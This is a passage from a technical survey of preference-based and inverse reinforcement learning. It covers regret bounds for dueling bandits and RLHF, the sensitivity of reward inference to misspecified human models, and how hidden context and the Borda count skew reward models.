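weak regret = Σ min{ ε(b*, b), ε(b*, b′) }

Suppose the best option beats A 60% of the time and B 70% of the time. Comparing A with B adds 0.3 to strong regret and 0.1 to weak regret. Comparing the best option with B adds 0.2 to strong regret and nothing to weak regret. Weak regret suits a person who sees two answers and uses the better one. Strong regret suits someone who has to experience both options, such as a passenger who sits through two drives. Strong regret stops growing only when the learner compares the best option with itself, which gives it no new information.

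Yue and colleagues' algorithm therefore explores first and then commits. It compares a candidate with every remaining rival in turn, drops rivals that are clearly worse, and switches to a rival that is clearly better. Once one option remains, it shows only that option. Expected regret is of order (K/ε) log T, where ε is now the best option's lead over the second best, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Telling two close options apart takes about 1/ε² comparisons, but each adds only about ε to the regret, so halving the lead quadruples the number of comparisons and doubles the regret.

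The proof assumes that the options have a consistent order and that the margins between them behave roughly like distances, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Later algorithms require only a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others more than half the time. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) describes one called Winner Stays, in which the winner of each comparison faces the next rival. With K options, its expected weak regret stays within a constant of order K² however long it runs, while the strong regret of its companion version grows with log T, where T is the number of comparisons.

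Papers also differ in how they score mistakes. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) gives each round a loss of either 0 or 1, so choosing an option almost as good as the winner counts the same as choosing a disastrous one. That is reasonable if the aim is to find the winner, but it doesn't measure how bad the losing options were.

### Optimism and random exploration

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, extend the loop to whole runs. In each round the learner picks two policies, runs each once, and asks which run was better. The answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a score that is linear in d known features of the run. Regret counts the average shortfall of the two policies:

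Regret(T) = Σ [ V(π*; r*) − ½ V(π₁; r*) − ½ V(π₂; r*) ]

An offline learner does well to be pessimistic, since it cannot check what the data cover poorly. An online learner can check, and the usual advice is optimism: treat an uncertain option as though it were as good as the data allow. If it really is good, the learner gains reward, and if not, the learner finds out. With comparisons, however, the uncertainty concerns the difference between two options, so the learner has to choose a pair. Pacchiano and colleagues do it this way:

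1. Fit the weights to all the answers so far by maximum likelihood.
2. Keep every policy that could still be the best, given the uncertainty in the weights.
3. Among these, choose the two policies whose expected features differ most in directions that past comparisons covered poorly.
4. Run both, ask for a comparison, and return to step 1.

Step 2 limits the regret from asking, because the surviving policies get closer to the best one as the estimate improves. Step 3 makes the answer informative. If the learner knows the transition probabilities, regret is at most of order κd√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. κ is again the reciprocal of the choice curve's slope at its flattest point, about 150 when rewards can differ by 5. If the learner must also learn the transition probabilities, the bound has extra terms that depend on the numbers of states and actions, but it still grows as √T.

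Step 3 searches over pairs of policies, which is computationally intractable even in small environments. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) replaces this search with a random draw. The method draws reward weights from a normal distribution centred on the current estimate and widest in the directions that the data cover poorly. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm finds a good policy for those weights, and the person compares a run of it with a run of the previous policy. A fixed share of the draws are optimistic, which is enough for the proof. Regret is at most of order √(κd³T), again ignoring logarithms. With κ = 150 and d = 10, the number in front of √T is about 387, compared with 1,500 for κd. The random draw adds a factor of √d, but the sharper analysis removes a factor of √κ.

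A variant of the method explores during learning without trying to earn reward. Its policies may be very poor throughout, so regret can grow in proportion to T, but its final policy is within ε of the best after about κd³/ε² rounds. For the same κ and d, with ε = 0.1, that is 15 million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues leave open whether one algorithm can guarantee both low regret and a good final policy.

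### Handing the problem to an ordinary algorithm

Reinforcement learning has a large stock of algorithms that expect a numerical reward. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, show that many of them also work with comparisons if an interface turns the answers into numbers. The interface keeps a set of reward functions that fit the answers so far, and one fixed run as a yardstick. When the algorithm requests the reward of a new run, there are two possibilities:

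- If all the reward functions in the set nearly agree on how much better the run is than the yardstick, the interface returns that number and asks nobody.
- If they disagree, it asks for the same comparison many times, converts the share of wins into a reward difference, and discards the reward functions that no longer fit.

The algorithm needs no more experience of the environment than it would with a true reward signal. The number of questions is at most of order

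d² / (α² g²)

ignoring logarithms, where d measures the complexity of the reward class (roughly the number of features, if rewards are linear), α is the smallest slope of the choice curve, and g is the error in rewards that the algorithm can tolerate.

Whether that number is small depends on d. Suppose runs last 10 steps, there are 100 states and 5 actions, the permitted loss is 1 out of 10, and people compare single actions whose rewards differ by at most 1. The algorithm then needs about 500,000 runs, ignoring constant factors. The formula gives about 650 million questions if every state–action pair has its own reward, but about 260,000 if the reward is linear in 10 features. The reduction saves human effort when the environment is complicated but what people want from it is fairly simple.

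The theorem assumes that the true reward belongs to the class, that the algorithm tolerates small errors in the reward (as most standard algorithms do), and that the choice curve is known and nowhere flat. Wang and colleagues prove that without the last condition, the best policy can be impossible to identify.

To see why, suppose people prefer a smooth pass to staying behind 73% of the time, staying behind to a near miss 88% of the time, and a smooth pass to a near miss 95% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a smooth pass is worth 1 more than staying behind, and a near miss is worth 2 less than staying behind. If 63% of attempts go smoothly, overtaking is worth −0.11 relative to staying behind. But another increasing choice curve could fit the same percentages, with 73% still at a difference of 1 but 88% at 1.5 and 95% at 2.5. Overtaking would then be worth +0.08, and we couldn't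 tell which curve is right from any number of answers. A person who always picks the better run is no easier to learn from, because their choices, like a perfectly optimal demonstrator's, don't show how much better it is.

Repeating a comparison helps only if the answers are independent. In practice, that means asking many people, so the recovered reward describes the group rather than any one of them.

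When preferences follow no reward function, Wang and colleagues instead aim to find the von Neumann winner, a policy, usually randomised, that does at least as well as any other in head-to-head comparisons. It exists even when preferences are cyclic and there is no Condorcet winner. If people judge only how a run ends, two copies of a suitable learning algorithm can find this policy by competing, with a reward of 1 for the preferred run and 0 for the other.

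The policy that wins the most comparisons may not earn the most reward, though. Suppose overtaking turns out slightly better than staying behind in 60% of runs and causes a crash in the other 40%, and people always pick the better run. Overtaking then wins 60% of the comparisons, however bad a crash is.

### When optimism stalls

Optimistic methods can also fail by choosing the wrong pair of responses to compare. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example with one good response, worth 1, and two bad ones, worth 0. The starting model produces all three with equal probability. VPO, a recent optimistic method, draws both responses in each comparison from its current policy, and in this example it measures rewards relative to the good response.

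If the first comparison involves only bad responses, it doesn't show how they compare with the good one, so the method optimistically rates them highly. The next policy then produces almost nothing else, and people compare the bad responses with each other again. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, VPO loses at least 0.5 in every round after the first until round exp(r_max/β)/2, where r_max is the largest reward the method allows and β is the weight on the penalty for leaving the starting model. If r_max is 1, that is about 11,000 rounds for β = 0.1 and more than 10²¹ for β = 0.02, which is close to the best values for InstructGPT.

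Always comparing new responses with the starting model's doesn't solve the problem, because if that model nearly always answers badly, every decent response beats it and the comparisons don't show which is best. Li and Yan instead compare each new policy with the one before it, as Schlaginhaufen and colleagues do, so that the standard rises as the policy improves. They prove a regret bound that grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)). The table illustrates this growth, leaving out the multiplier in front.

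| β | Exponent | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds | Extra rounds to halve the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 100 | 1,000 | 4 times as many |
| 0.02 | 0.505 | 105 | 1,071 | 4.06 times |
| 1 | 0.667 | 464 | 10,000 | 8 times |
| 10 | 0.917 | 4,642 | 316,228 | 4,096 times |

At the small penalties developers use, the rate is practically √T. The multiplier is the bigger obstacle. It grows only polynomially with the range of rewards and the number of possible responses, but one term is the square of the number of responses. With 100 responses, that term alone adds 10,000√T to the bound, so the bound is no better than assuming the worst in every round until T passes 100 million. The theorem also covers only a single prompt and assumes that the starting model doesn't heavily favour responses that people clearly reject.

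Avoiding exponential factors is still an advance. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) points out that earlier bounds for online methods grew exponentially with the reward range, which makes them useless when one response almost always beats another. Researchers had conjectured that this growth was unavoidable, but the paper disproves this with a new algorithm. Li and Yan conjecture that removing every exponential factor, including those in r_max/β, requires a rate slower than √T.

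### Regret under a penalty

Li and Yan's bound concerns KL-regularized regret, which scores each policy by the penalised objective from the first section, computed with the true reward, instead of by its value. Regret is the total shortfall from the highest-scoring policy. Several papers from 2025 prove that this regret grows only as log T. When T is a million, log T is about 14, while the square root of T is 1,000. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first such bound for online learning without a coverage assumption. Their learner observes numerical rewards. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, proved a logarithmic bound for learning from comparisons.

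The faster rate comes from the curvature of the objective, as in the fast rates for inverse reinforcement learning. A policy that is optimal for a learned reward falls short of the benchmark policy by β times the KL divergence between them, which grows with the square of the error in the reward. The error in round t is of order 1/√t, so the loss is of order 1/t, and the total over T rounds is about log T. Without the penalty, the loss can be proportional to the error itself, which gives a total of order √T.

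Wu and colleagues' method is also simple. It fits a reward model, finds the best policy for it under the penalty, and compares one response from that policy with one from the starting model. It needs no optimism because the penalty forces exploration. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no candidate policy can make a response more than exp(1/β) times rarer than it was in the starting model. The same factor multiplies the regret bound.

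| Source | Setting | Main assumption | Rate | Effect of a flat choice curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | K options | Consistent order among options | Regret (K/ε) log T | None separate from ε |
| Pacchiano and colleagues | Whole runs | Bradley–Terry, linear score, known transitions | Regret d√T | Factor κ |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | Whole runs | Bradley–Terry, linear reward, an algorithm that can plan for any given reward | Regret √(d³T) | Factor √κ |
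| Wang and colleagues | Runs or single actions | Known choice curve, robust algorithm | d²/g² questions | Factor 1/α², which is κ² |
| Li and Yan | Responses to one prompt | Bradley–Terry, reasonable starting model | Penalised regret T^((β+1)/(β+2)) | Polynomial in the reward range |
| Wu and colleagues | Prompts and responses | Bradley–Terry, rewards from 0 to 1 | Penalised regret log T | Fixed by the reward range, but a factor exp(1/β) from the penalty |

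The guarantees in the last two rows are weaker than they look, because the benchmark is a policy that by design still gives some worse responses. Suppose the starting model gives an excellent answer, worth 1, 1% of the time and a useless one, worth 0, otherwise. With β = 1, the benchmark policy gives the excellent answer 2.7% of the time, so a learner could have zero penalised regret and still give useless answers 97% of the time. The share of excellent answers rises to 60% with β = 0.2 and 99.6% with β = 0.1. But the factor exp(1/β) in the bound rises too, from 2.7 at β = 1 to about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.02. The bound is therefore strongest when β is large, which is also when the benchmark policy gives the fewest excellent answers. Wu and colleagues ran their simulations at β = 1, where their method did almost as well as optimistic ones.

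A better proof could shrink the exponential factor, but the logarithmic rate would still not hold at every penalty strength β. In *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study learning with K options and numerical rewards. They show that penalised regret is of order (K/β) log T, up to another logarithmic factor, when β is above √(K/T). Below that, it is of order √(KT), as in ordinary learning. With 100 options and β = 0.02, the logarithmic regime begins only after 250,000 rounds. They also warn that an algorithm with logarithmic penalised regret may have high ordinary regret.

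Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues that penalised regret is too strict in another respect, since it requires the learner to get the probability of every response right. Kang scores only the response the learned reward ranks first. The total loss by this measure stays below a constant however long learning continues, provided that the true reward is among the candidates and that every candidate puts its best response ahead of the rest by some minimum margin. This result supports using the reward model to pick one answer from the responses the starting model can produce, but it does not cover the quality of the randomised responses people saw during learning.

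### What fresh answers repair and what they cost

In the four-response example from the previous section, one unlucky answer made a learner choose a bad response, a₁, and no later data corrected it. An online learner with the same false belief would show a₁ to people. Since a₁ beats a₃ only 29% of the time, the chance that it wins at least half of 100 comparisons with a₃ is below 1 in 7,000. Online learners tend to correct overrated behaviour in this way, because they try it next. They may never try behaviour they underrate, which is why these methods need optimism, random draws or a penalty that keeps some chance of trying every response. If people misjudge what they see, new answers repeat the mistake.

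The learner has to try poor behaviour to find out that it is poor. Early on, almost any policy could still be the best, and Pacchiano and colleagues' method compares the two that differ most in untested ways. A regret bound counts poor behaviour as lost reward and treats each round as a fresh start, which makes no sense for mistakes that cannot be undone. Developers of language models can show bad answers to paid raters instead of users, and a car can practise in a simulator, but the feedback then covers only the raters' prompts and the simulated roads.

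Comparisons also take human time. At 30 seconds each, 10,000 comparisons take 83 hours, and the 15 million rounds in the earlier example would take 125,000 hours. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a proof that, in the worst case, regret of order √T requires a number of questions proportional to T. They reduce the waiting by collecting pairs of runs and asking about them in a batch once the pairs contain enough new information, so people can answer the questions in parallel. If there are 10 features, each run's feature vector has length at most 1, and they send a new batch whenever their measure of information doubles, then 10,000 rounds need at most about 100 batches.

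Their method also picks the most informative pairs in each batch and can stop asking early. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, it performed as well as training on the true reward and asked far fewer questions than the version that queried every round. The simulator's reward function supplied the answers, so the experiment did not test how people would handle the questions.

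## When the model of how people act is wrong

The answers in that pole-balancing experiment followed the assumed model exactly, but people's behaviour doesn't. Skalse and Abate cite Orsini and colleagues (2021), who found observable differences between human demonstrations and data generated from the standard models. The question is whether a mostly correct model of people still leads to a mostly correct reward.

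### Three standard models

Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that people choose actions by one of three rules. Let Q*(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, and let α be a noise level.

- Under the optimality model, the person takes only actions with the highest Q*(s, a).
- Under the Boltzmann-rational model, the person takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)/α).
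- Under the maximum causal entropy model (the entropy model of earlier sections), the formula is the same as the Boltzmann one, except that the value of an action includes a bonus for the choices it leaves open.

The two noisy models can make very different predictions. Suppose a driver can take the motorway, worth 1, or go through a town by any of ten routes, each worth 0. With α = 1 and no discounting, a Boltzmann-rational driver takes the motorway 73% of the time. A driver who follows the entropy model goes through the town 79% of the time, because having ten routes to choose from adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the town's value. This entropy bonus roughly captures people's tendency to avoid plans that one mistake would ruin, such as a train journey with tight connections.

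### What each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define robustness to a wrong model. Let f be the rule that the learner assumes and g the rule that the person actually follows. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward r̂ for which

f(r̂) = g(r*)

The reward r̂ would produce the observed behaviour if the assumed rule f were right. The rule f is robust to g if every such r̂ is close enough to r*. "Close enough" can mean that r̂ and r* have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The definition also requires that f would pass this test if it were correct, and that the person never behaves in a way that f makes impossible.

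In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate work out which errors the standard models tolerate.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the order of policies right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the best action is always the likeliest | Only a wrong noise level |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong noise level, and others with no simple description | Only a wrong noise level |

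A wrong noise level is harmless because it only rescales the reward. If the true noise level α is half what the learner assumes, every learned reward difference is twice as large as the true one, but no ranking changes.

The Boltzmann entry in the middle column is the most encouraging result. It allows people to make mistakes in any pattern, as long as in every state they take the best action more often than any other and sometimes take each of the others. But a driver who follows the entropy model breaks this condition. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality would see the driver go through the town 79% of the time and conclude that the town is better than the motorway by 1.3, when it is worse by 1.

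The order of policies is more fragile. Suppose overtaking is always worth 1 more than staying behind, but the driver is twice as noisy at night and overtakes 62% of the time instead of 73%. A learner that assumes constant noise infers that overtaking at night is worth only 0.5. It still finds the optimal policy of overtaking whenever possible. But if 60% of the opportunities come at night, it wrongly ranks overtaking only by day (0.4) above overtaking only at night (0.3, when the true value is 0.6). This error matters if the system can't follow the optimal policy.

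The optimality model tolerates no departure from its assumptions because it counts any action the person ever takes as one of the best, and any action they never take as worse. It counts even one habitual mistake among the best actions. If someone always takes the same one of two equally good routes, it counts the other as worse.

### Small errors in the model

Learners also have to assume a discount factor and a model of the environment. Skalse and Abate prove that for all three standard models, an error in either one, however slight, can put the learned reward at a STARC distance of at least 0.5 from the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1. (For the discount factor, this requires only that actions sometimes affect what happens next.)

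The proof uses the ambiguity described earlier, where two rewards produce identical behaviour under one discount factor and are at the maximum distance of 1 under another. Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.95, the learner assumes 0.9, and the system will use the reward at 0.9. Two people whose rewards are a distance of 1 apart at 0.9 can then behave identically, so the learner gives both the same r̂, which cannot be within 0.5 of both true rewards. If the system will instead use the reward at 0.95, the two people's rewards agree, but the learner may choose either of two rewards that fit equally well under its assumption and are a distance of 1 apart at 0.95.

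An error in the environment model can do similar damage. In the overtaking example with two similar roads, where 90% and 89% of attempts went smoothly, a sampling error of 0.1 changed the learned reward for a near miss from −8 to +1. A learner makes the same mistake if it assumes that 89% of attempts on the second road go smoothly when 90% actually do. More demonstrations would correct the sampling error but not the wrong assumption.

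Skalse and Abate also show that a model tolerates every small change in behaviour, whatever its cause, exactly when rewards that are far apart always produce clearly different behaviour. They prove that no continuous model has this property, which rules out both noisy models. For example, a Boltzmann-rational driver with α = 1 overtakes 50.25% of the time if overtaking is worth 0.01 more than staying behind, and 49.75% of the time if it is worth 0.01 less. The two rewards are exact opposites, but the overtaking rates differ by only half a percentage point.

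As Skalse and Abate point out, this theorem's proof only shows a problem for rewards very close to zero, which are unlikely and which a learner could exclude. In this example, a learner that gets such a reward wrong also loses only 0.01. However, behaviour reveals rewards only relative to noise. A very inattentive driver with α = 100 also overtakes 50.25% of the time when overtaking is worth 1 more, so a nearly even split does not show that the difference in reward is small.

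### A gym membership

The standard models all use exponential discounting, which gives a reward t steps away the weight γᵗ. Many behavioural studies suggest that people discount hyperbolically, with weight 1/(1 + kt). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates the difference with a gym membership and k = 1. Buying the membership gives a reward of −1. The person can then go home, which gives 0, or exercise, which gives −16 and then benefits worth 30 one step later.

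Before buying, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. After buying, exercise is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. Skalse and Abate distinguish three kinds of people. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises, a sophisticated person foresees the change of mind and never buys, and a naïve person buys the membership and then goes home.

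Now suppose that a naïve person also has Boltzmann noise with α = 1. They buy a membership 73% of the time, and once they have one, they exercise 27% of the time. A learner assumes Boltzmann rationality with γ = 0.9 and sets the reward for going home at 0. It draws two conclusions:

1. Exercise and its benefits are together worth −1, since the person usually skips them.
2. Buying is worth +1 in itself, since an optimal planner with this reward would never use the membership.

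A system that acted on this reward would buy memberships and leave them unused. Under the true reward with γ = 0.9, an unused membership is worth −1, while buying one and exercising is worth −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9.

The correct hyperbolic model would not solve the problem. A reward of 1 for buying, −1 for exercising and 0 for the benefits produces the same behaviour in a naïve person as the true reward. With γ = 0.9, this reward favours going home after buying, while the true reward favours exercise. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment whose runs always end, every reward has a counterpart like this, unless the person's weight on the next step equals γ.

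The right answer is also unclear, because the person wanted to exercise when they bought the membership and wanted to go home when they reached the gym. Choosing between these preferences is partly a judgement about which one should count, and behaviour alone doesn't settle it.

### Best fit and true reward

The fast rates for inverse reinforcement learning hold even when the model is wrong. They are consistent with these results because Skalse and Abate compare the learned reward with the true one, while Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare it with the best fit in the learner's class. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also don't assume that the expert is optimal for any reward in that class.

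In the gym example, a learner that uses the entropy model with α = 1 and no discounting fits one weight for buying and another for a gym session with its benefits. The best-fitting weights are 0.69 and −1, but the true ones are −1 and 14. The wrong weights perfectly predict the person's 73% chance of buying and 27% chance of then going, so the misfit term in the fast-rate bound is zero. By the large-sample formula, the expected KL divergence after 1,000 runs is only about 0.001. The learner therefore converges quickly to the wrong reward, with no sign of the error in the fit.

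*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* distinguishes statistical misspecification, where the learner's class cannot represent the behaviour, from behavioural misspecification, where the person does not decide in the way the model assumes. Under behavioural misspecification, the reward implied by the model is still well defined, but it may not be the person's own. This matters when the system is supposed to help the person. It hardly matters for imitation, since a system that copies the gym member will match their behaviour, including buying memberships and not using them.

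Limited attention can have the same effect. A driver may go over an ice patch because they didn't notice it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models attention explicitly and compares the result with standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes unlimited attention. The researchers give the standard method an extra reward for visiting ice so that it can account for the driving. Such a reward may describe the behaviour well, but a system that maximised it would steer towards the ice.

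Sometimes the records omit information that the expert used. A doctor may withhold a drug because of an allergy that the patient mentioned but nobody wrote down. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) warn that such gaps can make near-optimal decisions look like mistakes and so produce misleading rewards. Their method finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions look optimal.

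### Learning the person's biases from the same behaviour

If every fixed model is wrong, a learner could try to infer the model along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot determine both. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, the rule that turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. Even if the learner knows what the person would do in every situation, any reward fits that behaviour if paired with a suitable planner. The table shows three pairs of reward and planner that always fit the behaviour.

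| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the gym member |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | They are rational and want an unused membership |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | They always do what they least want |
| Ignores the reward and does what the person does | 0 for everything | They want nothing |

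Demonstrations in several environments can resolve the ambiguity when the behavioural model is known, but not here, because each planner already accounts for the person's behaviour in every environment. Whatever policy the system follows, its regret under some reward that fits the behaviour is at least half the largest regret possible.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and show that this doesn't help either:

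1. Applying a planner to a reward gives the person's behaviour, and this takes very little extra code. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. Each pair in the table takes only a little more code than the behaviour, so all three are among the simplest.
3. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward takes very little code. The true pair is therefore about as simple as one with exactly the opposite reward.

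These steps show that simplicity cannot rule out the wrong pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proof, that the right pair is considerably more complex. It has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and the same person may change their mind when the questions come in a different order.

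The results depend on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right pair has a very short program. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, a term with no agreed definition. But inventing a language that favours the right pair would require knowing which pair is right.

More data cannot distinguish between the pairs in the table. As the forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains, two hypotheses that always make the same predictions keep the same relative probability whatever anyone observes. Any of the pairs will do for predicting what the gym member does, but the choice of pair determines how to help them.

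### Assumptions that break the tie

People constantly judge what others want and when others are making a mistake, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions that don't come from observation, which they call normative assumptions. A simple one is that people usually do what is good for them, which rules out the planner that always does the opposite. A stronger version is that the best action is always the most likely one, which is the condition that makes the Boltzmann model find the right optimal policies. This version fails for the gym member if exercise is best, since they go home 73% of the time.

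Another option is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong poker hand, but Bob is betting as if his is even stronger. She calls. She may want the money and be judging by the cards, or she may want Bob to win and be judging by his confidence. These opposite rewards lead to the same action through different calculations. To use this difference, we would need to know what the quantities in the calculation stand for, which is much harder with a brain than with a short program.

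Skalse and Abate suggest combining demonstrations with other data. For example, a learner could ask the gym member whether they wish they had exercised. But an answer is also behaviour, so the impossibility result still applies. If the answer conflicts with what the person did, the learner needs a reason to trust one over the other. Giving more weight to a considered answer than to a choice made at the gym door seems sensible, but this is another normative assumption.

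Researchers have also tried to learn biases from data. One approach, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a promising first try, starts with a planner close to noisy rationality and lets it adapt to the person's behaviour. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues (2019) learned the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that earlier work on uncertain or suboptimal people assumes that their way of acting stays fixed, but someone new to the gym, for example, may still be finding out whether they like it.

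### How much better models help

The experimental evidence is limited but more encouraging than the theorems. Skalse and Abate report that Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested many models from behavioural psychology and found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the learned reward, but that making the model more accurate can reduce those errors. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied learners that are wrong about which options the person had, and showed that the result can be catastrophic.

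These findings are compatible with the worst-case theorems, which show that a small error in the model can lead to a large error in the reward, but not how often this happens. Experiments show what happens in the cases they cover, but those cases usually involve simulated people, whose true reward is known. The evidence supports building better models of people, but it doesn't show how good a model has to be before the rewards inferred with it are safe to use.

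A theorem by Villin and colleagues gives a milder result under an extra assumption. If a reward close to the true one explains the person's behaviour in every environment on the learner's list, the learned reward transfers about as well as the person's own behaviour, apart from the usual error from limited data. This covers someone who is slightly mistaken about the goal. It also covers a wrong noise level, provided the rescaled reward stays close to the true one.

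Data from a second environment can reveal when the assumption fails. Suppose another gym requires its members to exercise. The naïve person still buys a membership 73% of the time, because beforehand they still value the full plan at 1. The weights learned at the old gym, 0.69 for buying and −1 for a session, predict 42%. That gap would reveal an error that no amount of data from the old gym could, although it wouldn't show which part of the model was wrong.

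## When the model of how people judge is wrong

Comparing two outcomes takes no planning or willpower, so raters avoid some of the biases that distort behaviour. The gym member can judge that a year with exercise went better than a year without it. But raters' answers don't follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and some departures from it do far more harm than others.

Random errors mostly average out. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds, except that raters press the wrong button 10% of the time. A response that should win 73% of its comparisons then wins 68.5%. The fitted difference in reward shrinks from 1 to 0.78, but the better response still gets the higher reward. A developer who knows the error rate e can correct the shrinkage by replacing the observed win rate p̃ with (p̃ − e)/(1 − 2e).

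Systematic errors push the answers in the same direction every time. Suppose 51% of people prefer answer A by 1 unit, 49% prefer answer B by 100 units, and everyone picks the answer they prefer. If r* is the average over these people, B is better by 48.49 units. A learner that asks 1,000 random people finds a majority for A about 73% of the time. With 10,000 people this rises to 98%, and with 100,000 it is practically certain. The error arises even though no one made a mistake, because the learner treats the answers of many people as though one person had given them.

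### Where the Bradley–Terry fit converges

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study answers that depend on something the learner does not see, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed. They call this hidden context. With unlimited data in which all pairs appear equally often, the likelihood reaches its maximum when every response a satisfies

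Σ sigmoid(r̂(a) − r̂(b)) = Σ P(a chosen over b), summed over all other responses b

The fit therefore matches each response's total share of wins, but not necessarily its share against any particular rival. Since the left-hand side increases with r̂(a), a response with a higher total gets a higher reward. Ranking candidates by this total is an old voting rule called the Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned reward always gives the same ranking.

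The Borda count can disagree with both the majority and the average. In this example, the numbers are the value of three responses to two groups of people:

| Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 40% of people | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

If people always pick what they prefer, A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% of those with C, so its win rates add up to 1.2. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, which adds up to 1.4. The fitted reward is 0.31 higher for B than for A, only because the data include a response that everyone likes less than B. A developer could notice this error, since the fitted model predicts that A beats B 42% of the time and the data show 60%. The developer couldn't notice the error this way in the 51% example, because a Bradley–Terry model fits data on two responses perfectly.

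A better method of fitting the model would not solve the problem. If the 49% preferred B by 1 unit instead of 100, everyone's answers would stay the same, but A would be better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the order of the averages from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The Bradley–Terry fit gets the order right if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response, as might happen when people make rough guesses.

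That condition fails when a response matters a great deal to a few people. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot slightly better for most users and much worse for those who need the grant. They add that giving strong preferences more weight is also risky, because it favours whoever has the most extreme preferences.

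They propose learning a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number, so that a wide spread shows disagreement. They tested this on a dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. Scoring each answer by the first percentile of its distribution cut this to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

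### How much average value is lost

Noisy answers can reveal how strongly people feel, as noisy demonstrations did. If everyone in the 51% example followed the Bradley–Terry model with their own rewards, those who prefer A by 1 would pick it 73% of the time, and those who prefer B by 100 would practically never pick A. A would get only 37% of the votes. For A to keep its majority, the first group would have to pick it more than 98% of the time.

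Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much this helps. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and picks x over y with probability sigmoid(β(u(x) − u(y))). Here β measures how consistently people follow their preferences, and is unrelated to the KL penalty. The distortion of a method is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that the method finds, in the worst case and with unlimited data. If each person answers one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

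D(β) = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

| β | How often people pick a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Unavoidable distortion, D | Upper limit for RLHF without a KL limit, D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

To prove the lower bound, Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which either response is equally likely to win any comparison. Suppose β = 5 and 2.5% of people value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0. The other 97.5% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The minority's strong preference then offsets the majority's slight one in every comparison that includes the special response. On average, people value the special response about 2.5 times as much as any other, but it can't be identified from the comparison data.

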